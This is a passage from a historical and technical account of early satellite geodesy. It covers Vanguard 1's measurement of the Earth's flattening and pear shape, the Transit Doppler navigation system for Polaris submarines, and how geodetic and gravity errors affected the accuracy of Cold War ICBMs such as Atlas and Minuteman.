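(0.0000024/0.002166) × (6,378/8,688) × sin 34° ≈ 0.00045

which agrees with the observed 0.00042 to within its error. The distance from the Earth's centre to the perigee is *a*(1 − *e*), so a change of 0.00042 in *e* moves the perigee by 8,688 × 0.00042, or about 3.6 kilometres. Over 80 days the perigee sank 3.6 kilometres below its average height in the north and rose 3.6 kilometres above it in the south. The total swing was more than 7 kilometres, and the geoid undulation responsible for it was 15 metres high.

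The factor of more than two hundred arises because the effect of the third harmonic accumulates over many revolutions. The change in eccentricity on any one revolution is tiny, but the eccentricity keeps rising for the 40 days or so in which the perigee travels from its southernmost to its northernmost point, and Vanguard 1 made about 430 revolutions in that time. The effect then reverses, and the eccentricity falls for the next 40 days. *J*₂ appears in the denominator because it sets how fast the perigee turns. A larger bulge would turn the perigee faster and leave less time for the changes to accumulate.

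Surface gravity surveys had missed this pattern because much larger local anomalies obscured an anomaly of 4.7 milligals spread over a hemisphere. Cook compared several statistical analyses of the readings and found that few of their values for the broad harmonics differed significantly from zero.

### Metres on the ground

The change in flattening from 1/297 to 1/298.3 reduces the difference between the equatorial and polar radii by about 94 metres, from 21,475 metres to 21,381. If the Earth's volume stays the same, each pole is about 62 metres further from the centre than geodesists had thought, and the equator about 31 metres nearer.

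The third harmonic raises the geoid, or mean sea level, by 15 metres at the North Pole and lowers it by 15 metres at the South Pole. At lower latitudes the effect reverses, lowering the geoid by about 7 metres around 27° north and raising it by about 7 metres around 27° south. These heights are measured from the flattened ellipsoid, whose bulge is more than a thousand times larger, so the pear shape is not visible in a photograph of the Earth.

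The two corrections changed the ellipsoid on which geodesists would compute a worldwide system, and the gravity model for objects coasting above the atmosphere. They did not change the positions of towns on national maps, because those came from triangulation.

### What held the bulges up

Geophysicists found the pear shape the more disturbing of the two results. In *The Earth and Its Gravity Field* (1958), Heiskanen and Vening Meinesz had assumed that the Earth's gravity is very nearly that of a fluid at rest. On this view, rock slowly gives way under any load, so no large region carries much more mass than its share. The assumption extended the isostasy that Heiskanen used at Ohio State to the whole globe, and the two men called it the "basic hypothesis of geodesy".

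O'Keefe, Eckels and Squires tested a numerical form of the hypothesis, in which a region's average gravity anomaly in milligals, multiplied by its area in millions of square kilometres, should not exceed about 30. A square 1,000 kilometres on a side could have an average anomaly of up to 30 milligals, but a square 3,000 kilometres on a side could have only about 3. The third harmonic is positive everywhere north of about latitude 51°. The average anomaly there is only 2 milligals, but the region covers 58 million square kilometres, so the product is about 120, four times the limit. In each of the wide belts between the polar regions and the equator, the product is more than twice that.

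This mattered in practice to a gravity programme with few readings at sea. If the hypothesis held, there could be no large, broad anomaly in the unsurveyed oceans, and geodesists could safely assume that gravity there was close to normal. After the satellite result, they could no longer rely on that assumption, although the error in any one place was small.

Excess gravity implies excess mass, and the three authors calculated that this mass put a load on the crust of 20 million dynes per square centimetre, about 20 times the pressure of the atmosphere. Time magazine described it as an extra 200 feet of rock around the North Pole, over an area the size of the Atlantic. Supporting the load would require stresses of roughly the same size down to the core, or stresses about four times as large in the top 700 kilometres. The authors thought that either the mantle, the thick layer of rock between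 the crust and the core, was stronger than most geophysicists assumed, or slow convection currents within it were holding the surface out of shape.

The new flattening led to a similar conclusion. Cook combined *J*₂ with the precession of the Earth, the slow circling of its axis under the pull of the sun and moon. *J*₂ depends on the difference between the Earth's two moments of inertia divided by its mass and the square of its radius. Precession depends on the same difference divided by the polar moment of inertia. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives the polar moment, which shows how strongly mass is concentrated towards the centre. With that value, a formula that G. H. Darwin published in 1899 gives a flattening of 1/299.7 for a fluid Earth rotating once a day. The observed value was 1/298.2. Although the satellite data gave a smaller bulge than the textbook figure, it was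 still about 100 metres too large for a fluid Earth.

Walter Munk and Gordon MacDonald suggested in 1960 that the extra bulge was left over from a time when the Earth turned faster, and that the mantle had not yet adjusted to the slower rotation. They estimated a delay of 10 million years. Cook's revised figures gave 3 million, and American Spacecraft gives tens of millions. The range of these estimates shows how little could be learned about the mantle from the flattening alone. Munk and MacDonald learned more by calculating the harmonics that the continents and oceans would produce by themselves, which did not match the observed ones. For *J*₃ the continents account for −0.17 millionths out of −2.4. Most of the extra mass must therefore lie deeper, presumably in the mantle.

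In a passage quoted in American Spacecraft, O'Keefe wrote that the Vanguard results "swept this whole philosophy into limbo" and that the basic hypothesis was false. He was more cautious about what should replace it, since the Earth might be a liquid in motion or a solid with some strength. He thought this ambiguity had kept people from seeing how much had changed. His claim applied only to the largest scale, because Vanguard 1's orbit had no bearing on whether lighter rock below balances the weight of a single mountain range. Cook cautioned in 1963 that convection ought to show up mainly in the harmonics that vary with longitude, which nobody had yet measured reliably.

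### Later corrections

Doppler tracking of the US Navy's satellite Transit 1B soon confirmed *J*₃. King-Hele, Brookes and G. E. Cook (1980), in *Odd Zonal Harmonics in the Geopotential, from Analysis of 28 Satellite Orbits*, later put it at −2.530 ± 0.004 millionths, which raises the undulation from 15 to 16 metres. The flattening settled at 1/298.257, within the range of the first Vanguard results but well outside Buchar's stated error.

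The small error in the first *J*₃ came from the higher odd harmonics, as O'Keefe, Eckels and Squires had suspected in 1959. At inclinations near 34°, these partly cancel the effect of *J*₃. King-Hele and colleagues list the oscillation for Vanguard 2, which flew at 33°, and attributing all of it to *J*₃ gives −2.3 millionths. Separating the harmonics required satellites at many inclinations, and even then the early error estimates were too small. In 1963 A. H. Cook averaged the available results and gave *J*₃ as −2.41 ± 0.04 millionths, with *J*₅ too small to distinguish from zero. The 1980 value of *J*₃ differs from his by three of his standard errors, and *J*₅ turned out to be a tenth of *J*₃. His table of observed values gave *J*₄ as −0.8 millionths, half the later figure of −1.6, so O'Keefe, Eckels and Squires had been closer four years earlier using Vanguard 1 alone.

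With all the odd harmonics included, sea level at the North Pole is 45.1 metres further from the plane of the equator than at the South Pole. *J*₃ alone accounts for about 32 metres of that. The total is not certain to the nearest metre, because a second solution by the same researchers, with more harmonics, gave 43.5 metres, and a NASA model gave 41.9.

The most striking confirmation came from orbits inclined at close to 63.4°. At that inclination the factor 4 − 5 sin² *i* is almost zero, so the perigee rotates very slowly and the higher odd harmonics can push the orbit in the same direction for years. The perigee of Cosmos 373, a Soviet satellite at 62.9°, took more than four years to make half a turn, and its height oscillated by 58.7 kilometres either side of its mean.

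Harmonics that vary with longitude were much harder to measure. According to Guier, they shift a satellite by only a few tenths of a mile, and the shift reverses within a day, so an observer cannot wait for it to grow. Measuring it takes accurate readings on nearly every revolution from stations around the world. A network of radio receivers could provide these because, unlike cameras, it could work in daylight and under cloud.

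## Doppler tracking, Transit and the Polaris submarines

The US Navy built such a network because it needed to know the positions of its own submarines, which would carry Polaris, a ballistic missile it was developing. Surveyors can measure the launch point of a land-based missile in advance, but a submarine's launch point changes as it moves, so any error in its own position adds to the geodetic error. The National Academies' *Department of the Navy History in Space* puts the usual error of LORAN, the Navy's long-range radio navigation system, at one to two miles in the years after the Second World War. Two physicists came upon a better method while listening to Sputnik 1.

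### The Doppler curve

William Guier and George Weiffenbach worked at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) of Johns Hopkins University in Maryland, which did research for the Navy. On the Monday after Sputnik 1's launch in October 1957, they were surprised to find that apparently nobody there had tried to pick up its signal. Weiffenbach had a good receiver for 20 megahertz, the satellite's frequency, and Guier had a new tape recorder. As they recall in *Genesis of Satellite Navigation*, the Soviet engineers had set the transmitter about 1,000 hertz off 20 megahertz. A receiver tuned to 20 megahertz therefore produced an audible tone, which fell from about 1,500 hertz to about 500 during each pass.

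The tone fell because of the Doppler effect. Waves from an approaching source arrive more often than the source sends them out, and waves from a receding source arrive less often. If *ρ* is the distance to the satellite, *f* the transmitted frequency and *c* the speed of light, the shift in frequency is

Δ*f* = −(*f*/*c*) d*ρ*/d*t*

The received frequency is high and almost constant at first, drops rapidly as the satellite passes, and then levels off at a lower value.

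The total drop in frequency gives the satellite's speed. A shift of 500 hertz either way at 20 megahertz is one part in 40,000, and a 40,000th of the speed of light is 7.5 kilometres a second, about the speed of an object in low orbit. The two men did this calculation on the first evening and knew that they were hearing a satellite.

The middle of the drop gives the moment of closest approach. The distance is then neither shrinking nor growing, so the shift is zero.

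The steepness of the drop gives the distance at that moment. For a satellite that moves in a straight line at speed *v* and passes at distance *d*, the frequency falls fastest at closest approach, at a rate of

*f* *v*²/(*c* *d*)

For Sputnik 1 this rate is 7.5 hertz per second at a distance of 500 kilometres and half that at 1,000 kilometres. APL was already using the same method to estimate how closely a guided missile had passed its target.

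An orbit takes six numbers to describe, three for the satellite's position at some moment and three for its velocity. Kershner, in *Technical Innovations in the APL Space Department*, explains why a single Doppler curve can supply all six. Unlike an aircraft, which can turn at any time, a satellite follows a path that Newton's laws determine from its position and velocity at one moment. Guier and Weiffenbach assumed a set of six values, calculated the resulting orbit and Doppler curve, compared this curve with the recorded one, and adjusted the values until the two agreed. They also had to solve for the transmitter's exact frequency, its drift and the effect of the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. To find all nine unknowns, they needed the curve almost from horizon to horizon.

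Every organisation officially responsible for tracking satellites had chosen to measure angles instead of Doppler shifts. Kershner writes that the Doppler method remained controversial for years and that NASA especially was reluctant to believe the results. He led APL's space work, so he was not a neutral source, but NASA later adopted Doppler measurements, combined with distance measurements, for satellites near the Earth.

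### McClure turns the problem round

On 17 March 1958, the day Vanguard 1 reached orbit, their senior colleague Frank McClure called the two men into his office and asked whether they could reverse the calculation and find the receiver's position from a known orbit. This was easier, because latitude and longitude replaced the six orbital numbers, cutting the unknowns from nine to five. A satellite built for the purpose, with a steady transmitter and two frequencies to cancel the ionosphere's effect, would reduce the unknowns to three. The time of closest approach would place the receiver along the satellite's track, and the steepness of the Doppler curve would give its distance from that track.

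McClure had been spending part of his time at the Navy office responsible for Polaris, which wanted to know launch positions to within a few hundred feet if possible. The other proposals for navigating the submarines would have made them easier to detect. Enemies could have heard the active sonar used to map the sea floor, and a three-foot dish for finding the direction of satellites would have shown up on radar. A Doppler receiver needed only a simple antenna and transmitted nothing.

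McClure and Richard Kershner quickly worked out the main features of the system, which became Transit. The Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency funded it at first, and the Navy took over later. Yionoulis, in *The Transit Satellite Geodesy Program*, gives the first accuracy requirement as half a nautical mile (926 metres) and the eventual goal as a tenth of a nautical mile (185 metres). APL knew from the beginning that it could not reach either without better geodesy.

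### How a gravity error reaches the missile

The operational satellites circled the Earth over the poles every 107 minutes at a height of about 1,100 kilometres. Stations in Maine, Minnesota, California and Hawaii tracked them, and a centre in California used the data to predict each orbit up to 16 hours ahead. About every 12 hours a ground station loaded the latest prediction into each satellite's memory, and the satellite broadcast it along with a time mark every two minutes.

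Stansell (1968), in *The Navy Navigation Satellite System*, describes how a ship used the signal. Its receiver counted the beats between the satellite's signal and its own oscillator from one time mark to the next. The change in distance over that interval is

*ρ*₂ − *ρ*₁ = *λ*(*N* − *FT*)

where *N* is the count, *T* the two minutes, *F* the constant difference between the two oscillators, and *λ* the wavelength, three-quarters of a metre at 400 megahertz. A typical pass gave five or six counts. A small computer then searched for the latitude, longitude and *F* that fitted them best.

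The calculation assumes that the satellite is at the position given in its message. If the gravity model is slightly wrong and the satellite is 200 metres further along its orbit, it passes closest to the submarine about three-hundredths of a second early. The position in the message for that moment is 200 metres too far back, so the computer places the submarine 200 metres too far back. Because the orbits run over the poles, this error is to the north or south. If the satellite is too high or off to one side of its predicted track, the distance at closest approach changes instead, and the fix moves east or west.

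The submarine's inertial navigation errors grow with time, and the satellite fix corrects them. If the fix is 200 metres out, the crew will aim from the wrong place, and the missile will land roughly 200 metres from the target.

Gravity also acts on the missile in flight, but the new harmonics made little difference over the distances that Polaris flew. Vetter, in *The Evolution of Earth Gravitational Models Used in Astrodynamics*, writes that for flights shorter than the Earth's radius, analysts of the late 1950s and early 1960s generally included only *J*₂. Omitting it would have caused a miss of 2 kilometres at a range of 2,000 kilometres, and of 20 kilometres at about 6,000. The effects of the remaining harmonics were a few orders of magnitude smaller, because a flight of some minutes is too short for them to accumulate. Satellite geodesy could help Polaris much more by locating submarines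 and targets than by correcting the missile's path.

### Transit 1B and the missing harmonic

The first Transit satellite failed to reach orbit in September 1959. Its successor, Transit 1B, was launched on 13 April 1960 and worked for 89 days. APL calculated its orbit every day or two and found that the apogee rose for a month, from 7,125 kilometres from the Earth's centre to more than 7,128, when air drag should have lowered it steadily. Any prediction that allowed only for drag and the equatorial bulge would have been wrong in the same direction day after day.

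The average size of the orbit was shrinking as expected, so no unknown force was adding energy. But the ellipse was becoming more elongated, which raised the apogee and lowered the perigee. Kershner's curves for the data repeat after about 1,540 revolutions, a little over 100 days, in step with the perigee's rotation. O'Keefe, Eckels and Squires had traced the same oscillation in Vanguard 1's orbit to *J*₃ the year before. For an orbit of this size, inclined at about 51°, the modern value of *J*₃ gives a swing of 5.8 kilometres either side of the average. Kershner's curves show 5.4 kilometres for the perigee and 6.0 for the apogee.

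In this case the open literature directly helped a weapons programme, because a published explanation was already available when APL's predictions failed. The laboratory then improved slightly on O'Keefe's value, and three of its staff, Newton, Hopfield and Kline, published their work on the odd harmonics in *Nature* in 1961.

Early navigation errors were still as large as 1 kilometre when APL used an orbit fitted to the same day's data, and 2 kilometres when it used a predicted orbit. The ionosphere might have been responsible. Its effect on the signal is roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so that

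Δ*f* = −(*f*/*c*) d*ρ*/d*t* + *A*/*f*

where *A* depends on the state of the ionosphere during the pass. Measurements at two frequencies give two such equations, from which *A* can be eliminated. When APL repeated the navigation with different pairs of frequencies, the positions agreed to better than 10 metres. If the correction had been badly wrong, each pair would have given a different answer. Yionoulis reports that the laboratory concluded that the main errors were geodetic, and it put most of its research effort into the gravity field.

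### An equator that is not a circle

In 1961 Robert Newton at APL and Imre Izsak at the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory independently found that the equator is slightly elliptical. Newton used the motion of Transit 4A, Izsak used the motion of two satellites, and both published in scientific journals. The harmonic responsible has two high regions and two low ones around the equator. The coefficients Guier printed in 1965 imply that the equator rises and falls about 33 metres from the average and that its longest diameter runs from about 13° west to 167° east.

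Such harmonics briefly shift a satellite's position by several times the Navy's accuracy goal, so APL had to account for them in Transit. To measure them, APL used TRANET, a network of 13 Doppler stations that eventually reached from Greenland to Antarctica, with others in England, Brazil, Japan, Australia and South Africa. Once the model of the harmonics existed, the Navy could run Transit from American soil alone, but making the model had required data from around the world, as Heiskanen's project at Ohio State had.

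APL reduced the 200 to 400 readings from each pass to two errors at closest approach, one in the satellite's predicted position along its track and the other in its predicted distance from the station. For the model that Guier described in 1965, the laboratory used 1,662 passes of five satellites to solve for 70 gravity coefficients. It had to correct the station positions and orbits in the same calculation because an error in any of them could look like an error in gravity. A run took about 50 hours on one of the large computers of the day.

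William Kaula of the University of California checked the result against SYNCOM II, a communications satellite that circled the Earth once a day. Such a satellite stays near one longitude, where the elliptical equator pulls it steadily in one direction. Guier's coefficients predicted the acceleration of SYNCOM II's drift to within 1 per cent in one period and 8 per cent in another.

The new model improved tracking less than APL had hoped. Two polar satellites ran alternately ahead of and behind their predicted positions. One swung by 130 metres either way every 60 hours, while a third satellite in a slightly different orbit did not swing. Yionoulis traced the errors to gravity harmonics with 13 high regions around the globe. The satellite with the 60-hour swing made about 13.4 revolutions a day, so it met nearly the same part of the pattern on each orbit, and the small pushes added up until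 it drifted out of step with the pattern. The difference between 13.4 and 13 gives a cycle of about 59 hours, close to what APL observed.

### Accuracy by year

According to *The Transit System, 1975* (Black, Jenkins and Pryor, 1976), Transit first met its specification of a tenth of a nautical mile in 1963. It began continuous service in January 1964. Some published figures for its accuracy are the errors that remained after APL had fitted an orbit to tracking data, and others are errors in a receiver's position.

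| Date | Error | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | up to 2 km | position from a predicted orbit | Yionoulis |
| 1962 | 370 m | tracking | Yionoulis |
| 1963 | 102 m | tracking, harmonics to degree 4 | Yionoulis |
| December 1964 | 77 m | tracking, harmonics to degree 8 | Guier |
| About 1966 | 99 m | navigation, with the 13-fold harmonics added | Yionoulis |
| About 1968 | 25 m | navigation, 1967 gravity model | Yionoulis |
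| 1975 | 20–40 m | position on land from one pass | Black and colleagues |

Errors in the gravity model caused most of the position error for a stationary receiver. Guier found that most of the remaining 77 metres followed a pattern that repeated every day. He assumed that this part came from gravity, which would leave only 10 to 30 metres from other sources. Errors of this kind combine as squares, so the gravity model would account for at least 85 per cent of the total squared error. Stansell likewise attributed the orbit error, the largest for a fixed station, "almost entirely" to imperfect knowledge of gravity. He put instrument noise at about 9 metres and the uncorrected effect of the lower atmosphere at about 37.

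At sea, the vessel's own movement mattered more. Each knot of error in its assumed speed threw the fix off by about a quarter of a nautical mile, or 460 metres. Kershner therefore says gravity stopped being important for Polaris in 1964, when the model was good enough for the Navy's goal and air drag on the satellite and the estimate of the ship's speed were what limited accuracy. If he is right, the later improvement from 99 metres to 25 helped surveyors on land more than it helped submarines.

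### What the Navy published and what it withheld

The principle of Transit did not stay secret for long. In April 1960, the month Transit 1B was launched, Guier and Weiffenbach (1960) reported in an engineering journal article, *A Satellite Doppler Navigation System*, that a single satellite pass could give a position accurate to half a mile or better. That figure was close to the Navy's first requirement. Kershner and Newton described the system in a navigation journal in 1962.

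The early gravity results also came out quickly. Guier published the longitude-dependent harmonics to degree 4 in *Nature* in 1963, and he and Newton published a model to degree 8 in the *Journal of Geophysical Research* in 1965. Vetter is therefore mistaken when he writes that researchers had no complete unclassified model to degree 8 until the Smithsonian issued one in 1966. Guier estimated that anyone with the 1965 coefficients could track a satellite to better than about 100 metres.

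Later models were less open. The 1967 model did not appear in a journal until 1972, about four years after Transit began to use it, and Yionoulis gives no reason for the delay. According to Vetter, the Defense Department kept the finer detail of all its gravity models, including APL's, classified until late 1993. In the World Geodetic System of 1972, which drew heavily on Doppler data, the terms above degree 12, which describe features less than about 1,700 kilometres across, were secret.

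The Navy also withheld the details of the receivers and the calculations they performed. Until 1967 only Polaris submarines and a handful of surface ships used the system, although the satellites broadcast to the whole world. On 29 July that year Vice President Hubert Humphrey announced the release of these details, and manufacturers began to build sets for commercial ships.

Surveyors gained a great deal from the release. According to Kershner, the accepted position of Australia in 1959 was wrong by several thousand metres. By 1975 a surveyor who collected two days of Transit signals could find a position to within 1 to 5 metres on a single worldwide datum. Britain and Norway used such surveys to settle which North Sea oil wells lay on each side of their boundary.

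## What geodetic error cost a missile, from the 1957 estimates to Minuteman

The US Air Force, unlike the Navy, knew where its missiles would be launched from, but it had difficulty locating their targets, which were on another continent and mapped on a different datum. Two documents, both secret at the time, show how much American officials thought this reduced a missile's accuracy: a CIA document from November 1957 and the March 1959 article from the Air Force's *Air Intelligence Digest*.

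### The CIA's estimates of 1957

The November report, the CIA's *Probable United States and USSR Geodetic Accuracies Between ICBM Launch Sites* (1957), opens by treating launch sites as targets, since in a war each side would try to destroy the other's missiles first. A site could be "soft", spread out on the surface, or "hard", built underground. Its chances of surviving depended on its hardness and on how close to it the enemy's missiles could land.

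The CIA then distinguished a missile's operational errors, which it called random because they differ from one shot to the next, from errors in connecting the launch point and the target on the ground, which it called systematic. When the agency released the report in 2000, it withheld the next eleven pages.

The CIA's *A Summary of Estimated Soviet Capabilities in Geodesy, Gravimetry, and Cartography* (April 1957) gives figures for Soviet missiles aimed at the United States. The CIA assumed that Soviet surveyors could keep their error to one part in 100,000 over long distances, or about 260 feet in 5,000 miles. If they had also connected their survey to North America's, a missile fired from inland of the Bering Strait might have an error of 300 to 500 feet. The CIA doubted that they could do better than 1,000 feet in less favourable conditions. It quoted these figures as CEPs, although they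 describe a shift of the aim point rather than scatter around it.

Such errors were small compared with those of the missiles themselves, which the CIA thought were at least ten times larger. Better maps would have made little difference to a warhead that destroyed everything within four or five miles. The agency still took geodesy seriously because war plans might call for selective destruction, guidance would improve, and some targets were worth destroying but too numerous to justify a large warhead each. Surveys also took years, so a country had to begin them before it needed the results.

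In the April report, the CIA also warned that the accumulated geophysical error could be even larger than the error in position unless planners knew the gravity anomalies along the missile's path. The agency wrote that, as of 1957, test flights had not yet confirmed this theory.

The CIA ranked the gaps in knowledge by urgency. The most urgent was the "absolute" deflection of the vertical at launch points, meaning the deflection measured from an ellipsoid centred on the Earth rather than from a national datum. The next was gravity anomalies along the likely paths of free flight.

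### The Air Force's rule

According to the *Air Intelligence Digest* article, which the CIA later released, the Air Force had found printed charts good enough for its geodetic information until 1950. That year it reviewed what missiles would require and saw that it needed a new kind of target document. The article explained to intelligence officers how an error in such a document would affect a missile:

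total error = √(CEP² + geodetic error²)

All the cases in this table are the article's own, with the totals rounded to the nearest hundred feet.

| Missile's own CEP (feet) | Geodetic error (feet) | Total error (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,100 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,100 |
| 5,000 | 7,000 | 8,600 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

The top and bottom rows have the same total. The Air Force regarded a CEP of 1,000 feet as a "tremendous achievement", but a missile that accurate would do no better with a geodetic error of 5,000 feet than a much cruder one with good target data. The article described a total error of 7,000 feet as acceptable against a large area. Its illustrations showed what the same error would mean for an attack on a hardened missile base, a much smaller target.

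Under the rule, a geodetic error of less than 30 per cent of the CEP adds 5 per cent or less to the total. For a missile with a CEP of 5,000 feet, the Air Force could therefore ignore any geodetic error below 1,500 feet. It expected guidance to improve so much by 1962 that geodetic errors above 1,000 feet would seriously degrade accuracy.

The target data fell short of this. According to the Air Force article, the error for about a fifth of the targets in the Soviet bloc, including many important ones, ranged up to "an unknown quantity". No one could apply the formula to these targets because one of its two terms was missing.

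### Why an offset does not average out

The rule works for a single missile, because a planner who knows the likely size of the geodetic error but not its direction can treat it as one more source of uncertainty and add its square to those of the other errors. When several missiles are aimed at the same target, the rule obscures the distinction the CIA had drawn in November 1957.

Suppose that a warhead has to land within 3,000 feet of its target. If the whole error is random, with a CEP of 5,100 feet, the chance for one missile is

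1 − 2^−(3,000/5,100)² ≈ 21 per cent

Five missiles fired independently then have a 70 per cent chance that at least one lands close enough.

If a missile has a CEP of 1,000 feet and its target is 5,000 feet from where the map puts it, the total error by the Air Force's rule is again 5,100 feet. But these missiles cluster tightly around the wrong place, and fewer than one in a hundred will fall within 3,000 feet of the target. Firing more of them helps little because they all share the same offset. Five together have less than a 5 per cent chance of landing even one within that distance.

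An error in the tie between two continental surveys is worse in this respect than an error in a single target's position, because it shifts every target on the other continent in the same direction. A planner could not avoid it by spreading missiles over many targets.

Planners can remove a measured offset by moving the aim point, but no calculation made beforehand can remove random scatter. Better geodesy could therefore improve accuracy without any change to the missile. The offset was hard to measure for a target in a closed country, where nobody could fire a test shot and see where it fell.

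### The first satellite results, in feet

By the time the Air Force article appeared, Vanguard 1 had shown that the Earth's flattening was about 1/298.3, not 1/297, and that the northern and southern hemispheres differed slightly. A rough calculation shows how far a warhead would miss if planners left these findings out of their gravity model.

The asymmetry is the smaller of the two. At the North Pole, at sea level, the third harmonic increases the pull towards the Earth's centre by

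4 × |*J*₃| × *g* = 4 × 0.0000024 × 9.8 ≈ 0.00009 metres per second squared

This is twice the 4.7 milligals that O'Keefe, Eckels and Squires reported. Their figure is an anomaly on the geoid, which the harmonic has raised, while the gravity acting on a warhead depends on its actual distance from the Earth's centre.

An ICBM on a northern route spends about half an hour in free flight. It climbs to around 1,000 kilometres, where the effect is weaker, and it also crosses latitudes where the pattern is close to zero. A third of the polar value is a fair average. Over 1,800 seconds, the displacement comes to

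½ × 0.00003 × 1,800² ≈ 50 metres

A comparison with the equatorial bulge gives a similar answer. Vetter puts the miss from ignoring the bulge (*J*₂) at 20 kilometres for a range of about 6,000 kilometres. *J*₃ is about 450 times smaller, and scaling the miss down equally gives about 44 metres. A warhead's shallow descent can lengthen the miss along its track, so 100 metres (330 feet) is a reasonable upper figure for this crude estimate.

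The new flattening mattered more. It lowered *J*₂ by 0.9 per cent, and 0.9 per cent of 20 kilometres is 180 metres. An ICBM flies further than 6,000 kilometres, so its error might be twice as large, about 360 metres (1,200 feet).

Under the Air Force's rule, these misses add little to the total error of a missile with a CEP of 5,000 feet. Ignoring the pear shape would add 11 feet, and using the old flattening would add about 140 feet. Both misses are below the 1,500 feet that the Air Force could disregard.

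The CIA had feared a larger gravity error, but it was considering the combined effect of all the anomalies along the missile's path. Vanguard 1 had measured only the broadest anomalies, and the rest of the gravity field remained almost as uncertain as before.

### Did Vanguard 1 improve the aim of ICBMs?

The sizes of these errors already make it doubtful that Vanguard 1 sharpened the aim of the American long-range missiles of its time, although people often credit it with doing so. The satellite also did little for the needs the CIA had ranked highest, because its orbit could give neither the deflection of the vertical at a launch site nor the position of a town in the Soviet Union.

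The Earth's flattening was less of a novelty to military geodesists than to newspaper readers. In April 1957, before any satellite flew, the CIA recorded that the US Army Map Service had computed its own ellipsoid and considered it better than the Soviet one. Satellites later settled the value of the flattening, but the Army had not been relying on nineteenth-century figures before then.

*Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System*, a June 1960 study of the first American ICBM, still used the Clarke ellipsoid of 1866 as the shape of the Earth. It simulated missiles flying due north from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The ellipsoid's flattening is about 1/295, so the corresponding *J*₂ is about 2.3 per cent too large. In real targeting, this error would cause a miss of about 460 metres at a range of 6,000 kilometres.

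This is weaker evidence against the Vanguard claim than it looks. The engineers were only comparing payloads and guidance systems, and for part of the work they treated the Earth as a perfect sphere to save computer time, because its shape hardly affected the comparison. The people who targeted real missiles may well have used better figures. But the study shows that engineers could estimate the accuracy of Atlas without the satellite results.

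In its estimates, the other errors were much larger. At a range of 5,500 nautical miles, Atlas had a CEP of 0.44 nautical miles (2,700 feet) when steered by radio from the ground and 1.25 nautical miles (7,600 feet) with a fully inertial system. The Atlas engineers warned that these figures were optimistic because they left out uncertainties in geophysics, re-entry and the moment of engine cutoff. Together these would cause a further error of about half a nautical mile (3,000 feet), nine times the upper figure for the pear shape. Combined by the Air Force's rule, this error raises the radio-guided figure by half, to 0.67 nautical miles, but the inertial one by only 8 per cent.

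The Air Force turned to photographs to locate targets. The committee that set the U-2 spy plane's tasks had earlier decided, with the Air Force's agreement, that the plane need not collect anything for geodesy. In April 1958, a month after Vanguard 1 reached orbit, a memorandum sent with the CIA's *A Method for the Determination of Relative Coordinates for Missile Target Location* (1958) reported that the Air Force had now asked the committee to consider using the plane to improve the accuracy of control points, the known positions to which map-makers tie everything else. Flights over the most important targets in the western Soviet Union were expected to produce useful material anyway, so another CIA memorandum, *Requirement for Geodetic Accuracy*, recommended no special effort there.

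The Air Force article likewise described new reconnaissance systems as a way to help close the gap in target data. It listed the geodesist's tools, from steel tapes and theodolites to gravity meters and airborne radio ranging, but omitted satellites, although O'Keefe and his colleagues had published their finding that the Earth is pear-shaped only weeks before.

Vanguard 1 did show how to measure gravity where surveys were impossible, and gravity along the path of free flight was the second item on the CIA's list. Measuring it accurately enough to improve missile targeting took other satellites and several more years. By then, test flights had shown that the problem was real.

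### The unexplained miss at Ascension

Minuteman was a solid-fuelled ICBM that entered service in underground silos in 1962. The Air Force tested it by firing from Cape Kennedy (now Cape Canaveral) towards Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, where a "splash net" of instruments recorded where the warhead hit the sea. After each flight, engineers worked out how much each part of the system had contributed to the miss.

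*Calibration of the Impact Errors Due to G&G Uncertainties* (1966), a conference paper presented at Cocoa Beach near the launch site, reports that the measured errors from guidance, control, propulsion, warhead separation, re-entry and the measuring instruments never added up to the whole miss, and that the remainder was significant.

By early 1965, the engineers had concluded that the remaining error could come only from an inaccurate gravity model in the targeting equations, an incorrect target position, or both. They called these geodetic and geophysical (G&G) errors and counted them among the principal sources of error in the test programme. This was the test-flight confirmation the CIA had been waiting for in 1957. But the engineers had reached their conclusion by ruling out other causes, so it depended on how accurately they had measured everything else. An unrecognised fault in the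 guidance system would also have been included in the remaining error.

Ascension was a reasonably well surveyed target by the standards of the time. *Basic Elements of the Geodetic Problem*, the annex of about 1960 that the CIA later released, claims that gravity data had helped fix its position relative to Cape Canaveral to within plus or minus 500 feet. An error of that size would add only about 44 feet to a CEP of 2,800 feet, the figure for the version of Minuteman introduced in 1965, which is too little to notice from the CEP alone. But the error would have the same size and direction in every flight, so an engineer who had subtracted all the other errors could find it. Either the Ascension survey was worse than claimed, or the tests had become sensitive enough to reveal an error too small to notice in the CEP.

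The Minuteman programme had already received a new survey position for Ascension and better world gravity data in 1965. These came from Transit, from the geodetic satellite ANNA, and from SECOR, an Army system that measured distances to satellites by radio. TRW Systems, a contractor, then considered whether these satellites, or others planned for the next few years, could be used to measure the whole G&G error on the way to Ascension. It also considered ground surveys.

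TRW decided against all of them. The most accurate, quickest and cheapest method was to track the Minuteman itself with the radars already on the test range. In principle, a radar that follows the missile after its engines stop can measure its position and speed at the start of free flight. Engineers can use these and the gravity model to calculate where the warhead should land, then compare that with where it did land. The difference combines the errors in the gravity model and in the target's position, and engineers can correct the aim on that path without separating the two.

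The choice shows a limit to what satellite geodesy offered a weapons programme. Satellites were best at measuring the broad features of the gravity field, but the Minuteman engineers needed the combined effect of gravity along a single path, which their missile was already flying at the right height.

Their method could not be used for war, however, because a correction measured at Ascension applied only to Ascension. Minuteman's real targets lay on the other side of the Arctic, where there was no radar or splash net, and a missile flying there would pass through gravity that no test over the Atlantic had sampled. For targets in the Soviet Union, the Air Force had to rely on a gravity model of the whole Earth and on positions worked out from afar, and it did need satellites for both.

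### How the geodetic share grew

Minuteman became several times more accurate in little more than a decade. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a declassified report for the Air Force by the research organisation RAND, lists the CEP of each version. The table applies the 1959 rule to these figures. The third column gives the largest geodetic error the Air Force could ignore under its 30 per cent threshold. The last column shows what the total error would have been if the geodetic error had stayed at 1,000 feet.

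| Missile | CEP (feet) | Geodetic error at the threshold (feet) | Total with a 1,000-foot geodetic error (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman 1, 1962 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 5,100 |
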